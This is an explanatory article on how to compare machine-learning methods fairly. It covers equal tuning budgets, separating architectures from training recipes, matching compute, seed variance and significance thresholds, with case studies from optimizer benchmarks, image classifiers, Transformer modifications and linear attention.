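Whether a method should be penalized for having more hyperparameters depends on the claim. With five values for each setting, a full grid has 25 combinations for two hyperparameters and 15,625 for six. Someone choosing a method to use has to run that search, so all of the tuning should count against a fixed budget. Someone asking what an architecture can achieve at its best has reason to tune until the scores stop improving, and should then report how much tuning that took.

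A comparison with unequal tuning budgets can still be valid if the method with the smaller budget wins. Dodge and colleagues point out that more tuning of that method would not have changed the result. A team short of computing time can therefore use most of it to tune the baseline.

### LSTMs against their successors

Lipton and Steinhardt's main example of unequal tuning comes from Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017). *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* compared the LSTM with two newer designs, the recurrent highway network and one produced by an automated search, called NAS. An automatic tuner chose the learning rate, weight decay and several other settings for each design, while the number of weights stayed the same. One search took about 1,500 tries.

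The metric was perplexity. A model with a perplexity of 60 is as uncertain about the next word, on average, as if it were choosing among 60 equally likely words, so lower is better. These are test scores on Penn Treebank, a small standard collection of text, for models with 24 to 28 million weights:

| Design | Earlier published score | After tuning by Melis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 |
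| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| NAS | 64.0 | 59.7 |

Tuning improved the LSTM by 10.7 points and the highway network by only 3.2, probably because the highway network's inventors had already tuned it well. The ranking of the three designs changed completely after tuning.

The comparison slightly favored the LSTM, whose score is the best of three depths, whereas each newer design was tested at only one. The LSTM's worst depth scored 59.6, level with NAS but still clearly ahead of the highway network. On Wikitext-2, a larger text collection, every LSTM depth beat both newer designs. On single-character prediction, the LSTM and the highway network tied.

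Melis and colleagues also retrained the best settings with new seeds to check how much of the tuned scores was luck. The tuner's best validation scores were about one standard deviation better than the average of the reruns. If all 1,500 settings had been equally good, the best score would have been more than three standard deviations better than average by chance alone, so the tuner had mostly found settings that really were better.

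Settings also transferred badly between datasets. A one-layer LSTM scored 76.3 on Wikitext-2 with the settings chosen for Penn Treebank and 65.9 with settings tuned for Wikitext-2. That difference is larger than any gap between designs in the table above.

### Physics baselines after a small search

The Well is a 15-terabyte collection of physics simulations for testing networks that predict how a system changes. It reports scores for several networks and describes them as examples, obtained with little or no tuning and a limit of 12 hours per run. Later papers used those scores as baselines anyway.

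In *Performance of Neural Operator Baselines on 'The Well' Dataset*, Pincha, Dimnaku and colleagues (2026) retuned one of the networks, the Tucker-factorized Fourier neural operator (TFNO). The TFNO breaks a physical field into waves of different lengths, adjusts the longer waves with learned weights, and transforms the result back. They tried tens of settings per task, kept the 12-hour limit, and gave the network one earlier state of the system, whereas the published version received up to four.

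The error measure is the typical size of the prediction error divided by the standard deviation of the true values, so a model that always predicts the average scores 1. The retuned TFNO had lower error than the published versions of both TFNO and a closely related network on 15 of 17 tasks. On the median task, its error was 4.6 times smaller than the published TFNO error. On a task that models two fluids mixing, the published error was above 10 and the retuned error was 0.13.

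Some of the 15 improvements are tiny, and each result comes from a single seed. Two of the researchers also helped write the software library that implements these networks, so they have some interest in better scores. But luck is unlikely to explain errors that fell by 90% or more, and the researchers don't claim that TFNO is the best architecture. The other networks in the published table also had little tuning, and nobody has yet run the same search on them.

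The 12-hour limit also affected the results. Seven of the 17 runs were still improving when time ran out. One of the seven was for predicting sound waves in a maze. When the researchers repeated the search for that task with 36 hours per run, it chose a larger model with a lower learning rate, and the retuned TFNO's error fell from 0.023 to 0.005. The best published network for the task, a convolutional one, had an error of about 0.016, so the TFNO was better only with the longer limit. Nobody has run the convolutional network for 36 hours.

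### Claims of training twice as fast as AdamW

AdamW has been the standard optimizer for language models for years. For each weight, it keeps running averages of the gradient and the squared gradient, and moves the weight by the first divided by the square root of the second. Muon, the main alternative, treats a layer's weights as a matrix. If the matrix of averaged gradients is written as *U*Σ*V*ᵀ, where *U* and *V* contain directions and Σ contains their sizes, Muon's step is approximately *UV*ᵀ. This sets all the sizes to about 1, so a few large directions no longer dominate the update.

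*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) lists ten new optimizers with claimed speedups over AdamW. Eight of the claimed speedups are 2 times, one is 3 times, and one, for Soap, is 1.4 times. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still repeats the claim for Muon, saying that it reaches the same loss in roughly half as many steps.

Many of the papers took their AdamW settings from the recipe for GPT-3, a language model from 2020. When Wen and colleagues changed only the learning rate in that recipe, AdamW trained a model with 100 million weights up to 2 times faster. A new optimizer that is twice as fast as untuned AdamW may therefore be no faster than tuned AdamW.

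They then tuned AdamW and ten other optimizers in three phases. The amount of training data mattered as well as the model's size, so they measured the data in multiples of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per weight, since 20 is a common estimate of the most efficient ratio.

In the first phase, they tuned one hyperparameter at a time, trying every value on a grid and keeping a new value if it lowered the validation loss by more than 0.003. They went through the list repeatedly until no change helped. In one AdamW search, a longer warm-up, during which the learning rate rises from zero, cut the loss from 3.298 to 3.282, and a smaller batch cut it to 3.263. They did this for every optimizer in six combinations of model size and data, with models of up to about 500 million weights.

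That procedure required too much compute for larger experiments, so in the second phase they retuned only the hyperparameters whose best values had changed with scale. These were the learning rate, warm-up, weight decay and batch size for AdamW, but only the learning rate for Muon. This phase added six combinations.

In the third phase, they fitted a formula for each of these hyperparameters as a function of model size and data, and used it to choose settings for models with 1.2 billion weights. For AdamW, they also ran a full search at that size, and the formula's settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best one found.

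To compute a speedup, Wen and colleagues fitted a curve of AdamW's loss against the amount of training data, then used it to estimate how much data AdamW would need to match another optimizer's loss. If Muon reaches a loss with 10 billion tokens and AdamW needs 14 billion, the speedup is 1.4. The best optimizers, including Muon and Soap, were 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on small models but only about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion weights. Soap's inventors, who had claimed a speedup of 1.4, were among the few to have tuned AdamW separately.

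### Does the gain shrink with size?

In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues replied in December 2025 that the gain persists if the settings are right for the larger model. They tuned each optimizer on a model with 190 million weights and used theory to adjust the settings for larger models. For example, when a layer becomes twice as wide, AdamW's learning rate should halve, but Muon's should stay the same for most layers. The fraction of each weight that weight decay removes per step should halve for both.

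Under these rules, the optimizers Muon, Soap and Shampoo remained about 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW on models with up to 1.4 billion weights. When Qiu and colleagues left the learning rate and weight decay unscaled, the advantage quickly disappeared. When they scaled Muon's learning rate the way that suits AdamW, Muon's speedup fell below 1.1 on the largest model.

Small tuning errors matter this much because a language model's loss falls very slowly with computing power. If loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, then

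relative change in compute ≈ relative change in loss / 0.05

and a loss that is 2% too high looks like a 40% waste of compute. A setting that is slightly wrong for Muon can therefore hide its entire advantage.

The reply identifies a plausible weakness in the earlier study. Wen and colleagues used the same weight decay for Muon at the largest model size as at smaller ones, and they reported a full search at that size only for AdamW. But they had treated a hyperparameter as safe to leave unchanged only if doing so raised the loss by less than 0.0064. At a loss of about 3, that increase is equivalent to about 4% of compute, which is too little to reduce a speedup of 1.4 to 1.1. Errors in extrapolating to the largest model could have had a larger effect, but nobody has measured them.

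Qiu and colleagues' evidence also has limits. They did not count the optimizer's own computation, and they trained with only about 20 tokens per weight, while Wen and colleagues used up to eight times as much data. Qiu and colleagues did check their rules on the larger models by doubling and halving the learning rate and weight decay, and none of these changes improved the result.

Another benchmark, *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Semenov et al., 2025), ranked the optimizers differently. In its tests, AdEMAMix, which adds a much longer running average to AdamW, was the best overall. Basic Muon did poorly with small batches, but a version with weight decay on all its matrices did well.

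Wen and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement between their ranking and that of Semenov and colleagues to batch size. Semenov and colleagues' most thoroughly tuned experiments used 20,000 to 100,000 tokens per step, while Wen and colleagues used at least 400,000. Small batches give noisy gradients, and averaging gradients over many steps reduces that noise. Hardware may have determined the batch sizes, since Wen and colleagues had 128 Google chips and Semenov and colleagues seem to have used between one and eight Nvidia processors. At larger scale the batch sizes were closer, but Wen and colleagues found that learning rates two to eight times higher than those in the other study worked better. Each ranking may be right for its own batch size.

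### Optimizer measurements from 2026

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, June 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, again found that ordinary Muon was only about 10% faster than AdamW at 1.2 billion weights. The team then added Hyperball, which keeps the overall size of each weight matrix fixed, so that the learning rate directly controls how far the matrix turns at each step. With Hyperball, Muon was 20% to 30% faster than AdamW, and the lead grew with longer training.

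Hyperball also made tuning easier to transfer across model sizes. As models became wider or deeper, the best learning rate varied by a factor of about 1.4, compared with 2 to 4 for ordinary AdamW and Muon. This supports Qiu and colleagues' view that part of the lost speedup came from poor settings. But Hyperball also improves Adam, AdamW's predecessor, so if Muon is run with Hyperball and AdamW without it, some of Muon's measured advantage is due to Hyperball.

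The best settings also depend on the length of training. In *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis*, Everett and Qiu (2026) searched for the best learning rate at every model size and training length, up to 256 times the usual 20 tokens per weight. Linear learning-rate decay worked best for the shortest runs, and cosine decay worked best for runs eight or more times longer. Muon's advantage over AdamW stayed roughly constant as training lengthened. ADANA, an optimizer whose averaging windows lengthen during training, was well behind Muon in the shortest runs but overtook it in the longest. The largest model had only 253 million weights, so these results may not hold for models with a billion.

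Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, tested 23 settings each for AdamW and Muon on two small language models and two image-classification tasks. They selected the best settings on validation data, fixed every choice before looking at the test data, and then trained with each selected setting on five seeds. With equal data, Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 pairs of runs. With equal training time, Muon won on images but AdamW won on language, because the Muon code spent more than half its time on the optimizer step. Faster Muon code exists for large models, so the equal-time result may not apply to them.

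They also estimated the cost of trying fewer settings. For each optimizer, they picked some of the 23 at random and measured how much worse the best of those was than the best of all 23, using the average loss over training:

| Settings tried | AdamW | Muon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.52% worse | 13.66% worse |
| 5 | 0.42% worse | 1.69% worse |
| 10 | 0.09% worse | 0.67% worse |

On the language models, fully tuned Muon led by only 3% to 4% on this measure. The table's figures are averages over all four tasks, so the comparison is rough, but they suggest that Muon would lose that lead with one random setting and keep most of it with five. The figures also depend on which 23 settings the researchers chose.

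*Tune the Baseline First* (2026) applied the same kind of check to Muon-SW, a variant of Muon that changes the strength of weight decay during training. Its inventor had reported gains over constant decay, but a single shared value of weight decay can suit one version and not the other. Jointly tuning the learning rate and weight decay for both versions removed about 90% of the variant's advantage on the smallest model. The remaining 10% was consistent across seeds, and the share that survived rose to 13% and then 21% on larger models. The largest model used only 15 million weights at a time, far too few to predict the gain in a full-sized language model.

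## Separating the new idea from the training recipe

Equal tuning does not make a comparison fair if the two methods differ in more than the idea under test. New architectures often come with more training data, longer training, a larger network or newer augmentation (random crops, flips and blends that make the training images more varied). Some also start from a network pretrained on another dataset. If the baseline lacks these advantages, the new idea gets credit for any improvement they cause.

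Isensee, Wald and colleagues (2024), in *nnU-Net Revisited*, list examples from medical image segmentation, the task of marking which parts of a scan belong to an organ or a tumour. Some papers gave only the new network extra data or pretraining. Others compared a large network with smaller baselines, or combined the outputs of 20 networks on a leaderboard where other entries didn't. These extras can raise scores as much as years of new designs. On a set of kidney scans, pretraining alone raised one network's score by 2.5 points, from 85.8 to 88.3, while the best network in the main benchmark beat the 2018 baseline by 2.6 points.

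### Filling in all four cells

To find out what the new idea contributes, a team can train the old method with the new recipe and the new method with the old recipe. With the two original runs, that makes a two-by-two table (the accuracies are invented):

| | Old recipe | New recipe | Gain from the recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old network | 76% | 79% | 3 |
| New network | 77% | 81% | 4 |
| Gain from the network | 1 | 2 | |

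A paper that compares the new network in the new recipe with the old network in the old one reports a gain of 5 points. But the new network is worth only 1 point in the old recipe and 2 points in the new one. The difference between those two gains is the interaction:

interaction = (81 − 79) − (77 − 76) = 1

Of the 5 points, 1 therefore comes from the new network, 3 from the new recipe and 1 from their interaction, which appears only when the two are used together.

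A team that can do only one extra run should usually train the old network with the new recipe. Anyone choosing between the networks today would use the better recipe, so the gain that matters to them is 81 − 79 = 2 points.

### Old image classifiers in modern recipes

ResNet-50, a convolutional network from 2015, became a standard baseline on ImageNet, but its published accuracy ranged from 75.2% to 79.5% across papers. In *ResNet strikes back*, Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021) kept the architecture fixed and searched for a better training recipe. The usual reference version scores 76.1% after 90 epochs, or passes through the training data. Their best recipe reached 80.4% in 600 epochs. Longer training explains only part of the gain, because their 100-epoch recipe scored 78.1% even though it trained on smaller images.

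Wightman and colleagues also ran their three recipes on other networks, and some previously published gains over ResNet-50 shrank or reversed. ResNet-50-D, a slightly altered ResNet-50, had a published accuracy of 79.3%, 3.2 points above the usual baseline. When both networks were trained with the same recipe, its lead was 0.3 to 0.6 points. SE-ResNet-50, which adds a small module to each block, had a published lead of 0.6 points. It was 0.3 points ahead under one of the new recipes, and 0.4 and 1.1 points behind under the other two. Each result comes from a single run, and the recipes were tuned for the plain ResNet-50, which probably gives it a slight advantage.

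By then, vision Transformers had overtaken convolutional networks. They rely on attention, in which the network compares different parts of an image with one another, but they had also arrived with new training recipes. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, trained ResNet-50 with a recipe close to that of a leading vision Transformer, Swin-T. They then kept the recipe fixed and changed the network's design step by step, averaging three seeds each time:

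| Network | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50, usual recipe | 76.1% |
| ResNet-50, modern recipe | 78.8% |
| + layers redistributed, image cut into patches at the input | 79.5% |
| + a separate filter for each channel, wider network | 80.5% |
| + blocks rearranged, larger filters | 80.6% |
| + fewer activation and normalization layers, a different normalization | 81.5% |
| + separate layers for shrinking the image (ConvNeXt) | 82.0% |
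| Swin-T, for comparison | 81.3% |

The training recipe accounts for 2.7 points of the 5.2-point accuracy gap between the usual ResNet-50 and Swin-T. The 300-epoch recipe of Wightman and colleagues, which brings ResNet-50 to 79.8%, would account for 3.7 points. The finished network, ConvNeXt, uses no attention and needs about as many operations per image as Swin-T, so attention can't be necessary to reach Swin-T's accuracy at this size. Other researchers later rebuilt StyleGAN2 step by step in a similar way.

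The gain from a single step depends on the order of the steps. Liu and colleagues first moved the filters to a different place in each block, which cut accuracy from 80.6% to 79.9%, and then enlarged the filters, which brought it back to 80.6%. The two changes together gained nothing, although the larger filters appear to add 0.7 points when that step is considered alone. The comparison with Swin-T also isn't quite even, because ConvNeXt's design came from a search guided by ImageNet accuracy, while Swin-T kept its original design.

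### Thirteen years of loss functions

Metric learning, often used for image search, trains a network to turn each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar images get similar lists. The contrastive loss, from 2006, penalises embeddings that are too far apart for two images of the same class, or too close for two images of different classes. Later papers often claimed more than double its accuracy.

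Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020), in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, found that papers proposing new losses for metric learning had changed much more than the loss. One widely cited paper used ResNet-50, while its competitors used an older network called GoogleNet. Before any metric learning, the pretrained ResNet-50 scored 7.6 points higher than GoogleNet on photographs of birds. Papers also used embeddings of different lengths, and longer ones give higher accuracy. Several papers described a simple way of cropping the training images, but their code used a more effective one. The code for a 2019 paper also froze some of the network's normalization settings, which the paper didn't mention. According to a comment in the code, this added 2 points on the bird photographs.

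The old losses were also weak baselines. A batch of 32 images contains 496 pairs, but an influential 2016 implementation of the contrastive loss used only 16 of them. Most later papers copied its low scores.

Musgrave and colleagues gave 13 losses, and one combination of a loss with a method for picking informative pairs, the same pretrained network, embedding length, augmentation and optimizer. They tuned each loss with 50 rounds of automatic search on validation data, then trained it ten times with the best settings. These are some of the results, given as the percentage of test images whose nearest neighbour belongs to the same class:

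| Loss | Birds | Cars | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained network) | 51.1 | 46.9 | 50.7 |
| Contrastive (2006) | 68.1 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| CosFace (2018) | 67.3 | 85.5 | 75.8 |
| ArcFace (2019) | 67.5 | 85.4 | 76.2 |
| FastAP (2019) | 63.2 | 78.5 | 72.6 |

On the bird dataset, the 2006 loss scored highest. Musgrave and colleagues describe the trend from 2006 to 2019 as roughly flat. That is slightly harsh, since the best newer losses lead by 3 to 4 points on the other two datasets and the uncertainty is only a few tenths of a point. Still, those leads are far smaller than a doubling of accuracy.

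### Taking the new part out

Sometimes the cleanest control is an ablation. U-Mamba is a segmentation network that adds Mamba layers, a recent alternative to attention, to a convolutional network. Isensee and colleagues tested the version with Mamba layers only in the middle of the network, and it beat the original nnU-Net, the 2018 baseline, on all six datasets. When they switched off the Mamba layers, the network scored higher than U-Mamba on three datasets, the same on one, and lower on two, by 0.1 and 0.2 points. U-Mamba's improvement had come from its residual connections, shortcuts that carry a layer's input past that layer, which the original nnU-Net lacked.

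MedNeXt, a newer convolutional network, had the best scores on five of the six datasets, but part of its lead came from preprocessing. MedNeXt resamples each scan so that its points are equally spaced in all three directions, whereas nnU-Net often leaves wider gaps between slices. On a set of heart scans, equal spacing alone raised an nnU-Net network's score from 91.69 to 92.64, compared with MedNeXt's 92.65. On a set of abdominal scans, it closed about half the score gap.

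Several of these researchers had developed nnU-Net, and it came out well in their comparison. Their involvement matters little for the U-Mamba result, which depends only on switching some layers off. It is more of a concern for their finding that Transformers do worse than convolutional networks, because they trained almost every network from scratch. They acknowledge that Transformers may do better with more data and pretraining.

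### What "equal" can mean

A fair comparison should also give both networks the same resources. But two architectures rarely match in number of weights, arithmetic operations, memory and running time all at once. Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, reported several of these measures for dozens of variants of the Transformer, the design behind most language models. Four of them show the problem:

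| Model | Weights (millions) | Operations (trillions) | Training steps per second | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Transformer | 223 | 11.1 | 3.50 | 1.838 |
| Switch Transformer | 1,100 | 11.7 | 3.18 | 1.758 |
| Universal Transformer | 84 | 40.0 | 0.88 | 2.053 |
| Mixture of softmaxes | 232 | 16.3 | 2.24 | 1.821 |

The Switch Transformer contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few of its weights for each token. It beats the standard Transformer at a nearly equal number of operations, but has five times as many weights. For someone short of memory, the proper baseline is a standard Transformer with the same number of weights, 1.1 billion, which might well perform better. The Universal Transformer applies the same block of weights repeatedly, so it has few weights but performs many operations. *The Efficiency Misnomer* (2021) found that the ranking of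 these three designs reverses depending on how efficiency is measured. It warns that authors can mislead readers, perhaps unknowingly, by reporting only the measure that favours their model.

Mixture of softmaxes, which changes how the model computes word probabilities, has a loss 0.017 lower than the standard Transformer's after the same number of steps. But the standard Transformer could take 56% more steps in the same time. Its loss fell by about 0.34 over the last seven-eighths of training, so the extra steps would probably more than close the gap.

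Operation counts are a poor guide to running time because, as *The Framework Tax* (2023) points out, they ignore how many of the operations a processor can do in parallel. Running time itself depends on the code, as it did for Muon. Matching one quantity can also change another. When *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) replaced a small model's attention layers with Gated DeltaNet, a more efficient alternative for long texts, and kept all other settings the same, the model grew from 134.5 to 161 million weights. In *Preconditioned DeltaNet* (2026), equalising the number of weights across three such designs meant using blocks of 120 numbers instead of 128, which made training much slower because the code works best with multiples of 16.

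A careful team can match more than one resource at once. *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource* (Li, Xuyang, et al., 2025) compared mixture-of-experts networks with dense ones that had the same total weights, training computation and data. A network that uses a quarter of its weights per token can process roughly four times as many tokens for the same computation, and if data are limited, it can train on the same text several times. The mixture-of-experts networks could outperform the dense ones if the share of active weights was right.

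### One recipe for every Transformer

Narang and colleagues implemented the variants in one codebase and trained nearly all of them with the same settings, keeping either the number of weights or the number of operations roughly constant where they could. They tested the models on translation, summarisation, question answering and language understanding. Most modifications didn't help much. Those that did were mainly small changes (such as a different activation function), changes that made the model bigger or slower, or changes from people who had worked in the same codebase.

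To rule out coding errors, the team asked the inventors of 12 modifications to check the code, and the six who replied all approved it. The team also tested whether fixed settings had been unfair to the Universal Transformer by trying 25 configurations of it. The best cut its loss from 2.40 to 2.265, still worse than the standard Transformer's 2.182 at that stage. That 0.135 improvement is more than twice the largest gain over the standard model that any modification achieved at the same point. Some of it came from making the model slightly larger, but the test still makes it hard to conclude that settings matter little.

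Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) updated this work in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, testing 19 newer modifications on models with 1.2 billion weights. They used the same data and training recipe for every model and kept the number of operations within 0.13% of the baseline's. In average score across 12 tests, two modifications were clearly better than the baseline and five were clearly worse, after correcting for the number of modifications tested. One of the two better modifications, HybridNorm, failed to train at 3 billion weights with any of three seeds.

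The other results at 3 billion weights are more favourable than the paper's title suggests. Seven modifications that had beaten the baseline at the smaller size completed training at the larger one. All seven beat the baseline again, by 0.9 to 1.7 points, each by a wider margin than before. The modifications may help larger models more, but Zhao and colleagues trained the larger baseline only once, and an unlucky baseline run would make all seven look better.

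### When a common recipe is unfair

Zhao and colleagues didn't tune the modifications individually because they thought that would bring back the confounding they wanted to remove. But giving every method, including the baseline, the same tuning budget would have avoided that confounding, and a fixed recipe favours the long-established standard Transformer. They accept that their recipe puts some methods at a disadvantage and that HybridNorm might train with different settings.

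The clearest evidence that a shared recipe can decide the winner comes from Wightman and colleagues. They developed one recipe for ResNet-50 and another for DeiT-S, a vision Transformer of similar size, with the same number of epochs and the same batch size. Then they trained each network with both recipes:

| | Recipe tuned for ResNet-50 | Recipe tuned for DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.9% | 79.2% |
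| DeiT-S | 79.6% | 80.4% |

DeiT-S is 0.3 points behind in the first column and 1.2 points ahead in the second, a shift of 1.5 points. The standard deviation of ResNet-50's scores across seeds was only 0.1, so chance is unlikely to explain a shift that large. Two teams could each train both models with the same recipe and still reach opposite conclusions if they chose different recipes.

The same thing happens on a smaller scale in other studies. FastAP came last on all but one of the datasets in the table of losses above, but it performed about as well as the other losses on the bird photographs when Musgrave and colleagues raised the batch size from 32 to 256. Liu and colleagues used a running average of the weights for the final ConvNeXt models but not for the stepwise experiments, because averaging badly hurts networks with ResNet-50's kind of normalization. Using it throughout would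 have made ResNet-50 look much worse than it is.

If the question is which network is best when properly trained, each should have its own recipe, with equal effort spent on finding it. In the table above, DeiT-S then leads by half a point, 80.4% to 79.9%, but that lead comes from the network and recipe together. A team that wants to credit the architecture alone should publish all four cells of the table. If a different network wins under each recipe, there may be no single answer.

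### Attention and linear attention in 2026

Whether language models still need attention in every layer is now one of the main questions in architecture research, and recipes complicate the answer. When a model with ordinary attention writes the next token, it looks back at every earlier one, so its memory use grows with the text. A linear-attention layer keeps a table of numbers *S* of fixed size instead. In the simplest version, each token adds a value *v* stored under a key *k*, and the model looks up a query *q*:

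new *S* = old *S* + *kv*ᵀ, output = *S*ᵀ*q*

Newer versions such as Gated DeltaNet can also erase old entries. They save memory, but they tend to be worse at recalling a detail from much earlier in the text.

Recent comparisons control the recipe fairly well. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026), for example, holds the data, batch size, text length, numerical precision and hardware fixed, and lets only the number of layers vary between designs. In *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026) trained ordinary attention and four linear designs at about 340 million weights, using the same type of block and 15 billion tokens. The linear models' loss was within 0.04 of ordinary attention's on most tokens, but 0.12 to 0.22 higher on the 1.7% of tokens that completed a rare word pair from earlier in the text.

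Lindqvist and Orvieto found that the fixed table in their linear-attention models was large enough to recall more distant word pairs, but ordinary training hadn't taught the models to use it. The number of key–value pairs a layer can recall is roughly the number of entries in its table divided by 36, which predicts about 3,600 pairs for one layer of their language models. When they trained a single layer directly on the task, it recalled 3,442 of 4,096 pairs. They then changed the last fifth of the language models' training, repeating sentences within the text and giving more weight to tokens that depend on distant context. With this change, the models recalled distant word pairs as well as ordinary attention trained with the standard recipe, though general prediction got slightly worse. This shows that linear attention can recall more than it does under the standard recipe, but not that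 it would match ordinary attention if both used the new one.

Many developers now combine attention layers with recurrent ones. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, replaced three quarters of the attention layers in Olmo 3, an open language model with 7 billion weights, with Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent layer. They trimmed the new layers so that the two models nearly matched in weights (7.0 against 6.8 billion) and training speed. In pretraining on up to 6 trillion tokens, the hybrid matched Olmo 3's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, with 49% fewer tokens, and its loss on web text with 35% fewer. The training recipe also changed in a few small ways, but these changes seem unlikely to explain savings that large, and Merrill and colleagues also found better efficiency in fully controlled experiments on smaller models.

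The later stages of training are less well controlled. After pretraining, the hybrid was worse than Olmo 3 at code (17.1 against 19.6) and general question answering (66.8 against 68.5). It led in both after the next stage, but Merrill and colleagues had doubled the batch size and used a slightly different selection of data for that stage. It is therefore unclear from these scores whether the architecture or the recipe caused the improvement relative to Olmo 3.

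The headline result for long texts has a similar problem. On RULER, a test of recall from long inputs, the hybrid beat Olmo 3 by 14.1 points at a length of 64,000 tokens. The two models had used different methods to adapt to long texts:

| | YaRN (older method) | DroPE (newer method) |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | 70.9 | Not reported |
| Olmo Hybrid | 76.9 | 85.0 |

When both models use the older method, the hybrid leads Olmo 3 by 6.0 points. Switching the hybrid to DroPE, which removes the model's explicit information about word positions, adds another 8.1. Merrill and colleagues suspect that DroPE suits hybrids especially well because recurrent layers keep track of order anyway. Measuring that interaction would require the score for Olmo 3 with DroPE. The long-text stage uses 100 billion tokens, less than 2% of what pretraining used.

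## Repeating runs and deciding whether a difference is real

Two methods trained with the same recipe and tuning budget can still score differently by chance. The initial weights and the data order vary between runs, and some methods also add random noise to the data at every step. Processors working in parallel may add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding. An image generator also needs a random draw for every picture. A team that trains each method once sees only one of the scores that method could have produced.

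### Retraining and resampling

Some teams allow for chance by generating several sets of images from one trained network and averaging the FIDs. In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) measured how much of the variation in FID this captures. They trained SiT-B/2, a generator related to diffusion models, on ImageNet 25 times with the same recipe and different seeds. They then generated ten sets of 50,000 images from each network, which gave 250 FIDs.

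Each network's ten FIDs had a standard deviation of 0.137 on average. The standard deviation of the 25 networks' average FIDs was 0.438, 3.2 times as large. The 250 scores averaged 34.74 and ranged from 33.59 to 35.69, although only the seeds differed.

Variances of independent sources add, so one FID from one network has a standard deviation of about √(0.44² + 0.14²) ≈ 0.46. Generating unlimited images from that network would only reduce it to 0.44. An error bar based on resampling alone reflects only the 0.14, so it is less than a third as wide as it should be.

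Dufour and colleagues also varied one source of randomness at a time:

| What differed between trainings | Standard deviation of FID between networks |
|---|---|
| All three sources below | 0.438 |
| Noise added to the images during training | 0.336 |
| Initial weights | 0.294 |
| Data order | 0.221 |
| Rounding only (same seeds) | 0.047 |

If the three sources acted independently, the total would be √(0.336² + 0.294² + 0.221²) ≈ 0.50, so their effects overlap. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a stronger overlap for a language model with 300 million weights. The standard deviation of its loss was 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both did. Fixing one of the two seeds evidently removes little of the noise, although each figure comes from only five runs.

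The last row of the table comes from 24 training runs with identical seeds. Rounding differences alone made the weights differ by about 5% to 6%, but FID hardly changed.

Searching for lucky initial weights is also of little use. Dufour and colleagues combined ten sets of initial weights with 15 draws of data order and noise, and the set with the best average came first in only five of the 15 draws. Reporting the best seed is best-of-*k* selection, and the effect can be large. For the biggest model, the luckiest run needed 1 million steps to reach the FID that the unluckiest reached after 2 million, so someone comparing those two runs could mistake luck for a doubling of training speed.

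Larger models and longer training did not remove the variation between networks. Across four model sizes and many stages of training, the standard deviation between networks was usually 1% to 2% of the average FID, with a median of 1.3%. Tuning the guidance setting for every network and sampling seed cut the standard deviation to 0.67% for SiT-B/2, but eight of the 25 networks moved at least five places in the ranking. These results cover one family of generators on one dataset, and other models may be more or less noisy.

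### How large a gap has to be

Dufour and colleagues advise treating an FID gap below about 1.3% as inconclusive. That is sound, but a gap above 1.3% isn't conclusive either, because 1.3% is the standard deviation of one method's score and a comparison includes the luck of both. If each method has *n* runs with standard deviation *σ*, the difference between their averages has a standard deviation of *σ*√(2/*n*). On a bell curve, chance exceeds 1.96 standard deviations in either direction only 5% of the time, so

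gap needed = 1.96 × *σ* × √(2/*n*)

With *σ* = 0.44, the gap has to be about 1.2 FID with one run each, or about 0.55 with five runs each, to count as real. At an FID of 35, 1.2 points is about 3.5%. Elsewhere in the paper, Dufour and colleagues give thresholds of 2% and of 3% to 4%, and the higher one agrees with this calculation.

Better generators vary less in FID between training runs, but the gaps between methods are smaller too. At an FID of 15, a standard deviation of 1.3% is about 0.2 points, while published methods often differ by only 0.1. Establishing a 0.1-point lead would take about 30 training runs of each method.

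The formula assumes that the team knows *σ*. With five runs of each method, the team usually has to estimate *σ* from the ten scores, which raises the factor from 1.96 to 2.31 and the required gap to 0.64. With two runs of each, the factor is 4.30 and the required gap is 1.9.

A 95% confidence interval expresses the same uncertainty as a range. If a team repeated the whole experiment many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true average. For the 25 networks, the interval is 34.74 ± 2.06 × 0.438/√25, or 34.74 ± 0.18. Two methods can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap, though readers often take overlap to mean that there is no real difference. With *σ* = 0.44 and five runs each, both intervals are ±0.39, so two methods 0.6 apart have overlapping intervals even though 0.6 exceeds the 0.55 needed for significance. An interval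 for the difference itself avoids this confusion.

A team using this threshold can also miss a real improvement. If the true gap is exactly 0.55, the team will miss it half the time with five runs each, and would need about ten runs each to detect it 80% of the time.

### A warning from reinforcement learning

Reinforcement-learning researchers met this problem early because their scores vary so much. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) taught a simulated robot to run in ten training runs that used the same algorithm and settings and differed only in the seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and a test found the difference between them statistically significant (*t* = −9.09, *p* = 0.0016).

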